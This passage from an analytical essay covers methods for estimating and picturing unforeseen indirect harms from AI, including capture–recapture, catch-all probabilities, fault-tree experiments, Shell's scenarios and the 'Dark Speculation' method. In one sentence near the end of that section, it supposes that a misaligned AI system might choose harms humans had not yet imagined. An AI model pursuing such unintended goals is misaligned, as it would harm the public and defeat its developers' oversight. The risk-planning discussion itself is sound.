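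Two teams that share no sources can still underestimate the total, because some risks are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 200 risks. Fifty are conspicuous, and each team has a one-in-two chance of listing any one of them. The other 150 are obscure, and the chance is one in ten. Each team will list about 40 risks, and about 14 will be on both lists, nearly all of them conspicuous. The estimated total is (40 × 40) / 14, or about 114. The teams will have listed about 66 different risks between them, so they would think they had missed about 48, but the actual number is about 134.

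Capture–recapture also cannot account for harms that depend on concepts nobody has yet, because it estimates only the number of missing risks that teams like these could have thought of.

The estimate can also be too high. If the teams agree that one will cover biology and the other the economy, their lists will share few risks. The same happens if whoever compares the lists is too strict about what counts as the same risk. With lists of 40 and 30 risks, a strict reader who finds six matches gets an estimated total of 200, while a lenient one who finds 20 gets 60.

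The errors from shared reading and conspicuous risks seem likely to outweigh the others in practice, so if the teams did not divide up the work, they can treat 42 as a rough minimum. It is better to plan for the comparison from the start, using teams that come from different backgrounds, work without contact, and agree beforehand on how somebody else will match their entries.

### What published lists of AI risks have in common

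The largest collection of AI risk lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it. The March 2026 version sorts 1,725 risk categories from 74 documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

The median document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covers one and the broadest covers 20. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of documents, and cyberattacks and weapons in 60%. Risks from many AI systems interacting appear in only 7%, and the welfare of AI systems appears in only two documents.

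Slattery and colleagues give the share of documents that cover each subdomain, which is enough to calculate the average overlap. Two documents picked at random have about three and a half subdomains in common, out of the roughly eight that each covers.

These figures can also be used to test capture–recapture on a case with a known answer. Two average documents cover about 8.4 subdomains each and share about 3.5, so the estimated total is 8.4² / 3.5, or about 20. The documents contain at least 24, so the estimate is too low. This is because documents tend to cover the same popular subjects, which increases their overlap, as in the example of the 50 conspicuous risks.

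The documents also share sources. Slattery and colleagues found 13 of the first 43 documents they included by following citations to and from other documents, and nine through experts' suggestions. Three of the 74 have the same first author, Laura Weidinger. The collection is therefore more like the work of people who read each other than 74 independent attempts to list every risk. The researchers also left out documents in languages other than English and documents about a single industry or place, which would rule out a nurse's list of how AI is affecting her ward.

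Good–Turing gives an absurd result here. Every subdomain appears in at least two documents, so none was seen only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero. This happens because Slattery and colleagues designed the subdomains to fit the risks they had collected. They started from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy and revised it until it covered all the relevant risks.

The starting taxonomy shows how much a careful list can omit. Slattery and colleagues chose it partly because it was one of the most comprehensive, but it had no place for failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems or races between developers. The 2022 taxonomy dealt only with language models, so it's unfair to treat every gap as an oversight. But anyone who had used it as a general checklist would have missed safety and its failures, which are now the most common domain in the repository and appear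 in 78% of documents.

Another approach is to check whether new documents still add risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database began in August 2024 with about 770 categories from 43 documents. The next 13 documents added about 300 categories, the nine after those about 600, and the latest nine about 200. (These rounded figures add up to more than the current total.) That is roughly 18 categories per document at the start and 22 in the latest update, with no sign that new categories are running out.

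The rise is weak evidence of new risks, though, because the researchers recorded each category as its authors had worded it. If ten documents warn about leaks of personal data, the database may contain ten entries for what is essentially one risk. The total would keep growing even if nobody identified another new risk. Slattery and colleagues also point out the opposite problem, that authors use one word for different risks. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Until someone merges the duplicates and separates the ambiguous entries, the growth of the database is a poor guide to how many kinds of harm remain unlisted.

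Amodei's three examples are a small test of the subdomains. Dependence on AI conversation falls under "overreliance and unsafe use", and loss of purpose fits the subdomains on human agency and on the devaluation of human effort. Harm from successful, well-meant advances in biology has no obvious place, since the closest subdomains deal with weapons, unequal benefits and weak regulation. Three examples are far too few for an estimate, but the one that doesn't fit is the one most clearly caused by AI's benefits.

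Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist to ensure they consider risks comprehensively. A typical document misses two-thirds of the subdomains, so a team that adopted the checklist would probably improve on whatever single list it was using, but the data don't support the claim that the checklist would make its coverage comprehensive.

### A probability for "something else"

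A planner without a stable record or two independent lists still has to decide how much weight to give the harms she has missed. If she divides all of her probability among the harms she has named, she gives every other harm a probability of zero.

The philosopher Abner Shimony considered the same problem for scientific theories in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. He proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the named hypotheses is true, and reserving some probability for it. If a scientist later formulates a new hypothesis, its probability can come out of this reserve.

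Suppose a planner wants to explain rising distress among teenagers. She gives 0.54 to the effect of companion chatbots, 0.36 to pressure at school and 0.1 to "something else". If a colleague then suggests that AI tutors are cutting into the teenagers' sleep, and she thinks this deserves 0.04, she can take it from "something else" and leave the other two figures unchanged.

The catch-all is hard to update. To update any hypothesis, the planner needs to know how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose she gets a surprising result that would have had a 1% chance under either named explanation. If it would have had a 50% chance under "something else", the catch-all should rise from 10% to 85%. If it would have had a 2% chance, the catch-all should rise only to 18%. She can't tell which figure is closer, because she doesn't know what "something else" is. She can conclude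 only that she should start looking for other explanations when the evidence is unlikely under all the ones she has named.

The reserve can also run out. If the planner keeps 10% for the unforeseen and each discovery takes 1%, she will have nothing left after ten discoveries, even though they have shown that her lists keep missing things. The two-parameter rule avoids this. With the health service's figures, each new type slightly raises the chance of another, and each report of a known type slightly lowers it. Schipper cites the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argue that people who have often discovered possibilities they had missed should infer that there are more. A planner who takes this advice would add to the reserve after each surprise.

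In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances of existential catastrophes, events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, over the next hundred years. His estimates, listed in MichaelA's forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, include a catch-all of about 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity. That is a fifth of his estimate for all existential risks together (1 in 6) and more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war (1 in 1,000). He gives a separate estimate of about 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and dystopian governments, which are known unknowns because he can name them.

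Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the unforeseen risks anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. MichaelA finds this range surprisingly narrow and suspects that uncertainty about orders of magnitude may still be appropriate. That seems right, especially for unforeseen risks, which lack the kind of records and models that astronomers have for asteroids. A reader of the post adds that such events are too few to test the estimates directly. He suggests that the best anyone could do is test how well Ord's probabilities match reality on other questions and hope that the result carries over.

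The figure is still useful because it makes a judgement explicit. Readers who disagree can suggest another number, and anyone can compare the figure with how a government or foundation spends its money. An organisation that thinks a fifth of the danger is unforeseen but spends its entire budget on named risks should be able to explain why. One good explanation would be that named risks are easier to reduce.

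### When a new possibility turns up

Planners who set aside no probability for unforeseen possibilities have to take it from the known ones when a new possibility comes up. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they call reverse Bayesianism. As Schipper describes it, when a person becomes aware of a new event, the relative likelihood of the events she already knew about stays the same.

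Suppose that the planner had only two explanations for the teenagers' distress, with probabilities of 0.6 for chatbots and 0.4 for pressure at school. She then becomes aware of the AI tutors and decides to give them 0.1. The other two explanations have to share the remaining 0.9 in their old proportions:

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
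| Pressure at school | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| AI tutors | not considered | 0.1 |

Chatbots are still one and a half times as likely as school pressure. The name comes from running ordinary Bayesian updating backwards. If the planner later rules out the tutors, she scales the other two back up to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the 0.1 is her own judgement.

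The rule is appealing because merely thinking of a third explanation seems to be no reason to change one's mind about the other two. The methods for predicting new types partly support it. Schipper shows that the De Morgan, Ewens and two-parameter rules all satisfy reverse Bayesianism. He also shows that his condition about order does not guarantee it, so someone could meet the condition and still change the old ratios after a discovery.

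Critics object that a discovery often does bear on the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man whose partner says she has to work late. He then sees her going into his best friend's house. He had wondered whether the two were having an affair or were simply friends, and seeing this convinces him that it's an affair. Then someone points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. The party gets some probability, but what he saw also counts less strongly in favour of an affair, so an affair should become less likely compared with friendship.

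In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) works out when the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same. In his example, a patient knows of three diseases, A, B and C, that could explain his symptoms, and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that researchers have found two variants of disease C, and that the tests rule out one of them. The patient had never thought about variants, so he had no probability for what he has just learned.

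Piermont has the patient update in two steps. He first divides C's 1/4 between the two variants, perhaps equally, and then removes the variant that the doctor has ruled out and scales up what is left:

| Disease | Before | After dividing C | After ruling out C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C1 | 1/4 for C as a whole | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C2 | (included above) | 1/8 | 0 |

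A is still twice as likely as B, because nothing the patient learned rules out any part of either. B and C were equally likely at first, but B is now twice as likely as C. According to Piermont, the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities may change only if new evidence rules out part of one of them.

Some discoveries affect every possibility a person had considered. Suppose the patient learned that the clinic might have tested someone else's blood. That possibility doesn't fall under disease A, B or C, and his old probabilities barely limit what he should now believe about any of them. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift and argues that it can reasonably change all of a person's earlier beliefs.

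Reverse Bayesianism is therefore a sensible default for a possibility unrelated to the others. Before applying it, the planner should ask whether the discovery changes how she interprets evidence she already has. In the example, discovering the AI tutors could easily do so. If she had blamed chatbots because the distressed teenagers spent their nights online, and they were in fact using their tutors, 0.54 is far too high. If AI speeds up science as much as Amodei imagines, discoveries that upset several old estimates at once may become common.

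### How people judge what is missing

Most estimates of what a list leaves out come from people's judgement rather than a formula. Experiments suggest that this judgement is poor, even when people know the subject well.

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had seven main branches, the last of which was "all other problems", with more detailed causes under each. The researchers asked college students to divide 100 starting failures among the branches.

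Some of the students saw a shorter tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. The causes on those branches still existed, so they now belonged under "all other". If these students judged as the others did, "all other" should have received everything that the full-tree group had given to the missing branches, in addition to its original share. The averages, per 100 failures, were as follows:

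| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Short tree 1 (29 people) | Short tree 2 (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge too low | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
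| *What "all other" should have received* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

"All other" should have gained 39 failures with the first short tree but gained only about six. With the second, it should have gained 53 but gained only 15. The students assigned most of the difference to the branches still shown.

The figures for the first short tree are close to what one would expect if the students had not thought of the missing causes at all. If starting systems, ignition systems and vandals never stopped a car, scaling the remaining branches up to total 100 would give "all other" about 12.8, and the students gave it 14. They knew that cars have ignition systems, and would surely have agreed if someone had mentioned it. This was absent-mindedness, which counts as unawareness under Steele and Stefánsson's broad test.

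Experienced mechanics did better but still fell well short. When the researchers removed three branches from the tree, the mechanics raised their estimate for "all other" by only about half as much as they should have.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when the researchers split it into two. How someone divides a list can therefore change how large each risk seems. In the MIT repository, the domain on social, economic and environmental harm has six subdomains and misinformation has two. A reader could think the domain with six is much more dangerous, although the number of subdomains mainly reflects how the repository's researchers sorted other people's categories.

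These experiments compared people's estimates with those of a group that saw the full tree, not with how often each part of a car really fails. The full-tree group may also have underestimated "all other", because its tree was incomplete too. And a car that won't start is a familiar problem with a fairly short list of causes. People might judge gaps better in a subject they know is poorly understood, but it is at least as plausible that they would do worse, since they could not recall the missing causes even if they tried.

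People might give low figures because they reasonably assume that an expert drew the tree and left out only minor causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others. One is availability, meaning that people judge by the causes that come to mind, and a tree brings to mind the causes on it. (The same tendency helps make vivid stories persuasive.) The other is ambiguity, meaning that people may assign a missing cause to a branch that is still there, such as by counting a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem.

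Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was. They also examined separately which causes people thought of and which branches they put them on. People had clear expectations about what a credible tree should look like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimate to credibility. The main problem was availability, and ambiguity contributed where the tree's designers could not remove it.

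If this also holds for lists of AI risks, a warning that the list may be incomplete will probably not help much, because people's trust in the list was not the problem. Asking readers to write down the risks they can think of before they see the list seems more promising, because it brings other causes to mind. Clear definitions should reduce the ambiguity.

A risk team could also repeat the experiment on its own list. One group would see the full list and divide 100 points among the entries, including "something else". A second group would do the same with three entries removed. If the first group gave those three entries 30 points in total, and the second group gave "something else" only ten points more than the first group did, the team's members would be allowing for about a third of what was removed. They are unlikely to do better with harms that nobody has thought of, so their figure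 for "something else" on the full list is probably too low.

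## How illustrative scenarios are made and chosen

In the fault-tree experiments, people overlooked causes that nobody had shown them. A scenario shows people a possible cause in enough detail for them to see how it would work. Military strategists and oil companies developed the method long before anyone applied it to AI.

### From nuclear war to oil

In the 1950s Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so he had no past cases to work from. He later ran exercises for large companies at the Hudson Institute. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners at the oil company Shell, joined one in 1967, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of Shell's scenarios. The exercise produced two pictures of the world up to 2000, one of harmony and free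 trade, the other of growing tension, protectionism and government control.

Shell once planned with forecasts. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail when a major shift makes a company's whole strategy obsolete.

His team's first four scenarios at Shell's head office didn't help much either. They varied economic growth, taxes on oil, and demand for coal and nuclear power. Managers already knew these were uncertain, and they couldn't see what to do with the numbers.

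The planners then asked what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so it would probably prefer higher prices to higher output. In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios. In three, a disruption to the oil supply raised prices sharply, and in the other three the world somehow had enough oil.

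Wack used one of the reassuring scenarios to show managers what their own optimism required. His team called it the "three-miracles" scenario:

- Oil companies would have to find very large reserves in every oil region at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each region, so if the regions were independent, the chance of success in even three of them would be under 3%.
- Producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even when they had no use for the money.
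- No war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to cover it.

A risk team could do the same with the belief that AI's unforeseen effects will be manageable, by writing down everything that would have to go right.

No more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Wack concluded that, besides writing a good document, he had to change each manager's "microcosm", the mental model that determined which options the manager considered. Harvard Business Review (2013) similarly describes Wack's plausible stories as a way to win senior executives' attention, and notes that Shell's method was never really about prediction.

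*Ghost in a Shell* gives a less flattering account, in which Shell also used its scenarios to warn Western governments about OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and to promote futures in which oil companies played a leading and virtuous role. Anyone who chooses which futures other people picture has some influence over what those people do. This is a reason to be careful with scenarios from anyone with a stake in the subject, including the head of an AI company.

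### What a scenario claims

People often misread scenarios as failed predictions or worst cases. The table compares four kinds of statement, all about new chemicals designed with AI.

| Kind | What the author claims | Example | A fair objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | This will probably happen | Within five years, companies will apply to sell ten times as many new chemicals a year | It didn't happen |
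| Worst case | Nothing worse is plausible | A chemical in most drinking water turns out to cause infertility | Something worse is plausible |
| Exploratory scenario | If these conditions hold, this could follow | If applications rise tenfold and budgets stay flat, regulators will skip long-term tests | It would not follow |
| Illustrative example | This is one possible harm of a wider kind | A new food-packaging coating harms people because nobody tested its long-term effects | It couldn't happen, or it tells us little about the wider kind |

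An illustrative example can be right even if the event it describes never happens. This makes it easy to defend, perhaps too easy, because almost any story is an example of something. It should at least describe a possible course of events and help people recognise related harms.

The more detail an author adds, the less likely the exact story becomes. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 33% chance of happening. The general kind of harm it illustrates is more likely, because it could also happen in other ways.

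The same scenario can also go from a possibility to a certainty as evidence comes in. Wack's team presented the oil disruption as one of two families of possibilities in 1972, but by 1973 they considered it certain and left open only its timing, its size and how people would react. Wack compared such "predetermined elements" to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which people downstream can expect a flood within days.

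### Building a scenario step by step

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define scenario building as setting out the causal steps that link a source of risk to a harm. For an indirect harm it helps to work through six parts. In the example of the new chemicals, they might look like this:

1. Driving change: AI lets companies design new coatings, plastics and solvents ten times faster.
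2. Actors and incentives: manufacturers want to sell before their rivals do. The regulator has enough staff to review 50 substances a year and now receives 500 applications. Ministers want the jobs.
3. Causal chain: the backlog grows, and manufacturers complain. The regulator starts to accept computer predictions in place of two-year tests. The predictions are good for familiar substances but poor for a new family of coatings, which manufacturers put on food packaging.
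4. First visible effects: laboratories that test drinking water find compounds they can't identify.
5. Harm: years later, doctors link one of the coatings to kidney disease.
6. Points where people could stop it: the government could hire more reviewers, the regulator could keep the two-year test for anything that doesn't break down in water, or the laboratories could report unknown compounds to a central office.

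Nobody in this scenario attacks anyone or misuses AI, and the design tools work as intended.

The second part is important because nobody intends an indirect harm. The writer has to find out what each person wants and work out what happens when they all pursue it. Wack's team checked their account of Iran by imagining themselves in its position, and decided they would have done the same. The chemicals scenario is more convincing because it doesn't need a lazy or corrupt regulator. An honest one with 450 unread applications and an angry minister might well take the same shortcut.

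Engineers use several diagrams to map causal chains, and Touzet and colleagues adapt them to AI. An event tree starts with an initial event and branches forward to its possible results, while a fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its possible causes. A bow-tie diagram joins the two at a central event. Working in both directions is useful because going forward from the backlog leads to the coatings, but going back from the polluted water might also lead to imported packaging, which the regulator never saw.

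Some chains also contain feedback loops. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks that follow a straight path from those that involve feedback. For example, if overworked reviewers resign, the backlog grows faster and more of them resign. A writer who lists the steps in a straight line would miss this and probably underestimate how fast the problem grows.

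The first visible effects are the easiest part of a scenario to leave out, because the story makes sense without them. But they make the scenario useful for monitoring by giving planners something to measure before the harm occurs.

Finally, a scenario that nobody could stop at any point gives planners nothing to do, and its writer has often forgotten someone who would respond to the danger. If laboratories in a scenario find a strange compound in the water and nobody does anything for years, the writer has to explain why.

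### How "Dark Speculation" combines stories and estimates

Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot help people compare risks. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce scenarios and estimates together. One group would write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, and insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would estimate how likely and how costly each one is.

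Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for using illustrative scenarios. The US government's terrorism insurance programme sends insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack on a named city and asks what it would cost them. Insurers can work out which of their clients are in the area without having seen such an attack.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into three classes:

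- observed events, which have already happened
- imagined events, which somebody has described but which have not happened
- events that "God alone knows", which nobody has thought of

An event can move from the unknown class to the imagined class when a writer describes it, and to the observed class when it happens. Events never move back in this model, because nobody is assumed to forget an event once it has been seen or described. This assumption is optimistic, since real organisations lose reports and staff.

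The work goes in rounds:

1. An agency writes one narrative. The agency could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government.
2. Underwriters estimate the event's probability and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the figures into an estimate of all the risk that people have observed or imagined so far.
5. It publishes the narrative and the new estimate.
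6. It writes another narrative, and the process repeats for as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds its cost.

The rounds are meant to help people avoid what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. An analyst who relies only on past events will make this mistake with any catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, unless she happens to think of it herself. Carpenter and colleagues give a formula for how far off she will be on average:

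bias = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the expected number of such events a year, ξ is the average loss when one occurs, and π is the probability that the analyst notices the risk without organised speculation.

Suppose that a certain catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. If the analyst has a 0.3 chance of noticing the risk, the bias is

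(0.3 − 1) × 0.02 × $50 billion = −$0.7 billion a year

The analyst understates the risk by $0.7 billion a year on average. Any one analyst either includes the whole $1 billion or misses it completely, so if ten worked separately, about three would include it.

When there are several risks, their biases add together. Suppose there is also a 10% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, and the analyst has a 0.9 chance of noticing it. This adds only $0.02 billion to the error. Speculation is therefore most useful for risks that are both large and easy to miss. It becomes less useful as more people discuss the risk. If public discussion raised the analyst's chance of noticing the first risk from 0.3 to 0.8, the understatement would fall to $0.2 billion.

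She will also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year, which matters to an insurer deciding how much to keep in reserve. For the $50 billion catastrophe alone, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $7.1 billion. In the model, an analyst with a 0.3 chance of noticing that catastrophe makes an average estimate that corresponds to only $3.9 billion.

An important weakness of the formula is that it measures the analysts' error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth. Suppose the real chance of the catastrophe is 0.2% a year, which makes the expected loss $0.1 billion, but a frightening story leads the underwriters to say 2%. Their estimate of $1 billion is then $0.9 billion too high. Analysts who don't speculate, and who accept the underwriters' figure whenever they notice the risk, would average $0.3 billion, which is only $0.2 billion too high. The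 formula would still record an understatement of $0.7 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues call this danger hyperanxiety. Their main protection against it is to separate the writers from the underwriters, so that whoever invents a disaster doesn't also decide how likely it is. This seems sensible, but it works only if the underwriters are sceptical and have some basis for their figures. No one can check an estimate for an event that never happens. The model allows for random errors in the estimated losses, which cancel out on average, but not for a shared tendency to guess too high or too low.

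Adding up the estimates is also difficult. If two narratives describe different routes to the same blackout, and the underwriters price the blackout both times, the total counts it twice. If they price only the exact events in each narrative, they may leave out most of the ways a blackout could happen.

### What the method leaves out

The estimate doesn't include events that nobody has imagined. Each successful round of speculation removes one event from this group, but nobody can tell how many remain. The formula leaves them out because an analyst misses them whether or not she speculates.

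Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that speculation could make this problem worse. An analyst who has worked through fifty disasters may feel she has covered nearly everything, while one who has worked through none may assume that a great deal is missing. The fifty scenarios improve the estimate of known risks, but they don't justify emptying the reserve for "something else".

The method also treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses, and Carpenter and colleagues deliberately ignore the part of a risk that builds up gradually. Their examples of AI catastrophes are failures of transport or power systems, the release of new pathogens, and military escalation. An underwriter could estimate the cost of a power cut, but it is hard to see how she would price millions of people gradually losing their sense of purpose, or which year she would assign the loss to. At least two of Amodei's three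 examples are gradual, so the method in "Dark Speculation" suits them poorly, although writing detailed stories and having somebody else judge them could still help.

Events may also come in clusters, whereas the basic model treats them as independent. Publishing every narrative could help people who want to cause harm. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might choose harms that humans had not yet imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private for this reason, though fewer people could then improve them.

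### Choosing a few from many

A team that is good at writing scenarios will soon have more than it can use. Wack later called the six scenarios of 1972 "far too many" and regretted that they had no names that conveyed what drove each one.

Picking the most alarming few is tempting but wasteful, because alarming scenarios often resemble one another. Three criteria help more. The chosen scenarios should work through different mechanisms, they should have different visible effects, and other people should not already be watching for them. Suppose that a team has five candidates and time to follow two:

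| Scenario | Mechanism | First visible effects | Who is already watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested coatings reach shops | New products outpace the regulator | Unknown compounds in water | Few people |
| Untested food additives reach shops | New products outpace the regulator | Unexplained allergies | Some doctors |
| AI-written lawsuits swamp the courts | Cheap AI work overloads an institution | Longer waits for trial | Court administrators |
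| Trading programs set each other off | AI systems react to one another | Sudden swings in prices | Financial regulators |
| Junior engineers stop learning their trade | People lose skills they no longer practise | More failures in professional exams | Few people |

The coatings and engineers scenarios make a good pair because they work in unrelated ways and would first show up in different places. Few people are looking for either. The team would learn less from following the coatings and additives scenarios, because both depend on the same overloaded regulator.

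The team should apply this rule with judgment. If the additives could kill a million people and the engineers' lost skills would only make bridges more expensive, the team should accept some overlap and watch the additives. People may also neglect a scenario because it is far-fetched, so the team should be able to explain why others have missed it, for instance because it falls between the responsibilities of two government departments.

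Chin offers a more systematic way to check that scenarios differ. He describes risks along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task
- whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both
- whether it involves one AI agent or several interacting ones
- whether the path to harm is straight or involves feedback
- whether the harm stays with the people involved or spreads to others
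- whether it is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect

Chin used these dimensions when choosing six catastrophic risks to study. He chose three because AI companies commonly test for them, and the other three partly because they combined the dimensions in different ways. He also notes that people often neglect second-order effects, such as political unrest that follows mass unemployment. A team that found only direct effects in its set of scenarios would know to look for second-order effects next.

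The seven dimensions don't show which differences matter most. The coatings and additives scenarios match on all seven, which correctly suggests that they are near-duplicates. But the scenario about engineers' lost skills might also match them on most of the seven, even though its mechanism is quite different. The checklist is more useful for finding that a set of scenarios is narrow than for proving that it is broad.

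Who chooses the scenarios also matters. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writers may favour events that resemble ones they have already seen or imagined, events that are too dramatic or not dramatic enough, and fields they know well. They recommend using varied teams and having someone examine how the scenarios were developed. Wack always included one scenario close to what managers already expected, because they were likely to reject a set in which everything seemed alien. This is a reason for a risk team to keep one familiar harm in the set, even if others are watching for it.

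### How Amodei's three examples compare

Amodei describes each of his examples in a few sentences, so it would be unfair to expect finished scenarios. Comparing them with the six parts shows how much work remains to complete them.

| Part | Advances in biology | Unhealthy changes to life | Human purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving change | A century of medical progress in a few years | Billions of AIs much smarter than people | AI that does most valuable work |
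| Actors and incentives | Not specified | Businesses seeking custom, and users who consent | Society as a whole |
| Causal chain | Enhancement makes people smarter but less stable or hungrier for power | People become addicted, convert to an AI's religion or let an AI direct them | People still tie their worth to economic value after they stop producing it |
| First visible effects | Not specified | Delusions, suicides and romances linked to chatbots | Not specified |
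| Harm | Left open | A life without freedom or pride in achievement | Loss of meaning |
| Where people could stop it | Responsible use | AI models that serve users' long-term interests | Separating self-worth from economic value |

The second example is the most developed, and the only one with effects that people can already look for.

The three examples involve fairly varied mechanisms. The biology example depends on the speed of science, the second on products that people use every day, and the third on what happens to self-respect when work loses its value. Amodei says that the third is related to the second. The three look more alike on Chin's dimensions, because in each of them nobody intends the harm and the AI succeeds at its task. This is expected, since the category excludes attacks and misuse. More surprisingly, none of the three centres on an institution that can't keep up, such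 as a court or a regulator, even though Amodei's main worry here is the pace of change.

The examples differ more in their mechanisms than in their visible effects. Loneliness, distress and withdrawal from ordinary life could be signs of either the second or third example, and it would be difficult to tell which was responsible. The effects of the biology example would instead appear in clinics and drug trials. That example also best meets the criterion of neglect, since it was the only one with no obvious place in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

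Another objection is that examples like these follow the news. Amodei links the second one to current concerns about chatbots, and a writer who starts from today's headlines is likely to imagine a larger version of today's problem. This is the Lucretius problem again. The criticism is fair for the second example but applies less to the other two, where Amodei refers back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his earlier essay about the benefits of AI. That may be a different bias, towards subjects he has already written about.

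Following the news also has advantages, because a harm with early signs is easier to measure and decision-makers are more likely to take it seriously. A set therefore shouldn't be filled with headline subjects, but the objection is a weak reason to leave them all out. Amodei's set has one such subject out of three, which seems reasonable. The three are good enough to start with, but a team with room for a fourth should probably add a scenario about an overloaded institution rather than another way for chatbots to harm their users.

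### Scenarios written by language models

Amodei says that brainstorming with the creator of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, could easily produce dozens more scenarios like his second example. A language model could generate that many in minutes. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that humans, language models or teams of both could write the narratives for "Dark Speculation", but they don't test how good the models' scenarios would be.

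Carpenter and colleagues discuss a related experiment. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play terrorists planning a biological attack, and found that access to a language model made little appreciable difference to how viable their plans were. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment also tested only a harm the organisers had named in advance. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found other ways to use the models to cause harm. The experiment did not address that question, which is closer to what scenario writers need to know.

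Using a model to write narratives would not reduce the cost of assessing them. Suppose a narrative costs $10,000 to write and $40,000 for underwriters to assess. If a model wrote it for free, the total cost would fall by only a fifth. A model could produce a thousand narratives overnight, but assessing them all would cost $40 million, so most of the effort would go into choosing which ones to assess.

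The number of scenarios may also be misleading. A thousand scenarios from one model are less independent than scenarios from a thousand people, because they all draw on the same training texts. The model could easily keep describing harms that people have already written about at length, which are the ones a team least needs help with. Sorting the scenarios by mechanism before counting them would show how many distinct ideas they contain.

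A team could test a model by choosing harms that became known only after its training ended and asking it for scenarios in the relevant field. Judges would then compare its scenarios with those of human writers, without knowing the source of each. The model could be useful without outperforming the humans if it described some real harms that they had missed, and few enough implausible ones that people could still find the real ones.

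## How a scenario becomes a watch item

A planner can turn a scenario into a watch item by asking, for each link in its causal chain, what people would see early if that link held. She then needs an indicator, a record of its normal level, a threshold, someone to watch it, and an agreed response. Much of this method comes from Cold War intelligence, and analysts still propose new versions. *Combating Surprise*, a CIA article from 2022, describes one that requires a "pathway of antecedent steps or conditions" leading to a future event.

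### Working through a causal chain

In the scenario about AI-designed chemicals, an overloaded regulator drops its two-year tests, and an untested food coating causes kidney disease. The table turns four links in that chain of events into watch items. All the figures are invented.

| Link | Indicator | Baseline | Threshold | Who watches | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications outgrow the regulator's staff | Applications waiting over a year | 10 | 100 | The regulator's head of reviews | The ministry funds more reviewers or publishes its reasons for refusing |
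| Computer predictions replace long tests | Share of approvals without a two-year test | 5% | 15% | The national audit office | Auditors have a sample of the approved substances tested |
| A coating gets into drinking water | Unidentified compounds per 1,000 water samples | 4 | 8 | A central water laboratory | Chemists identify the compounds and test them for harm |
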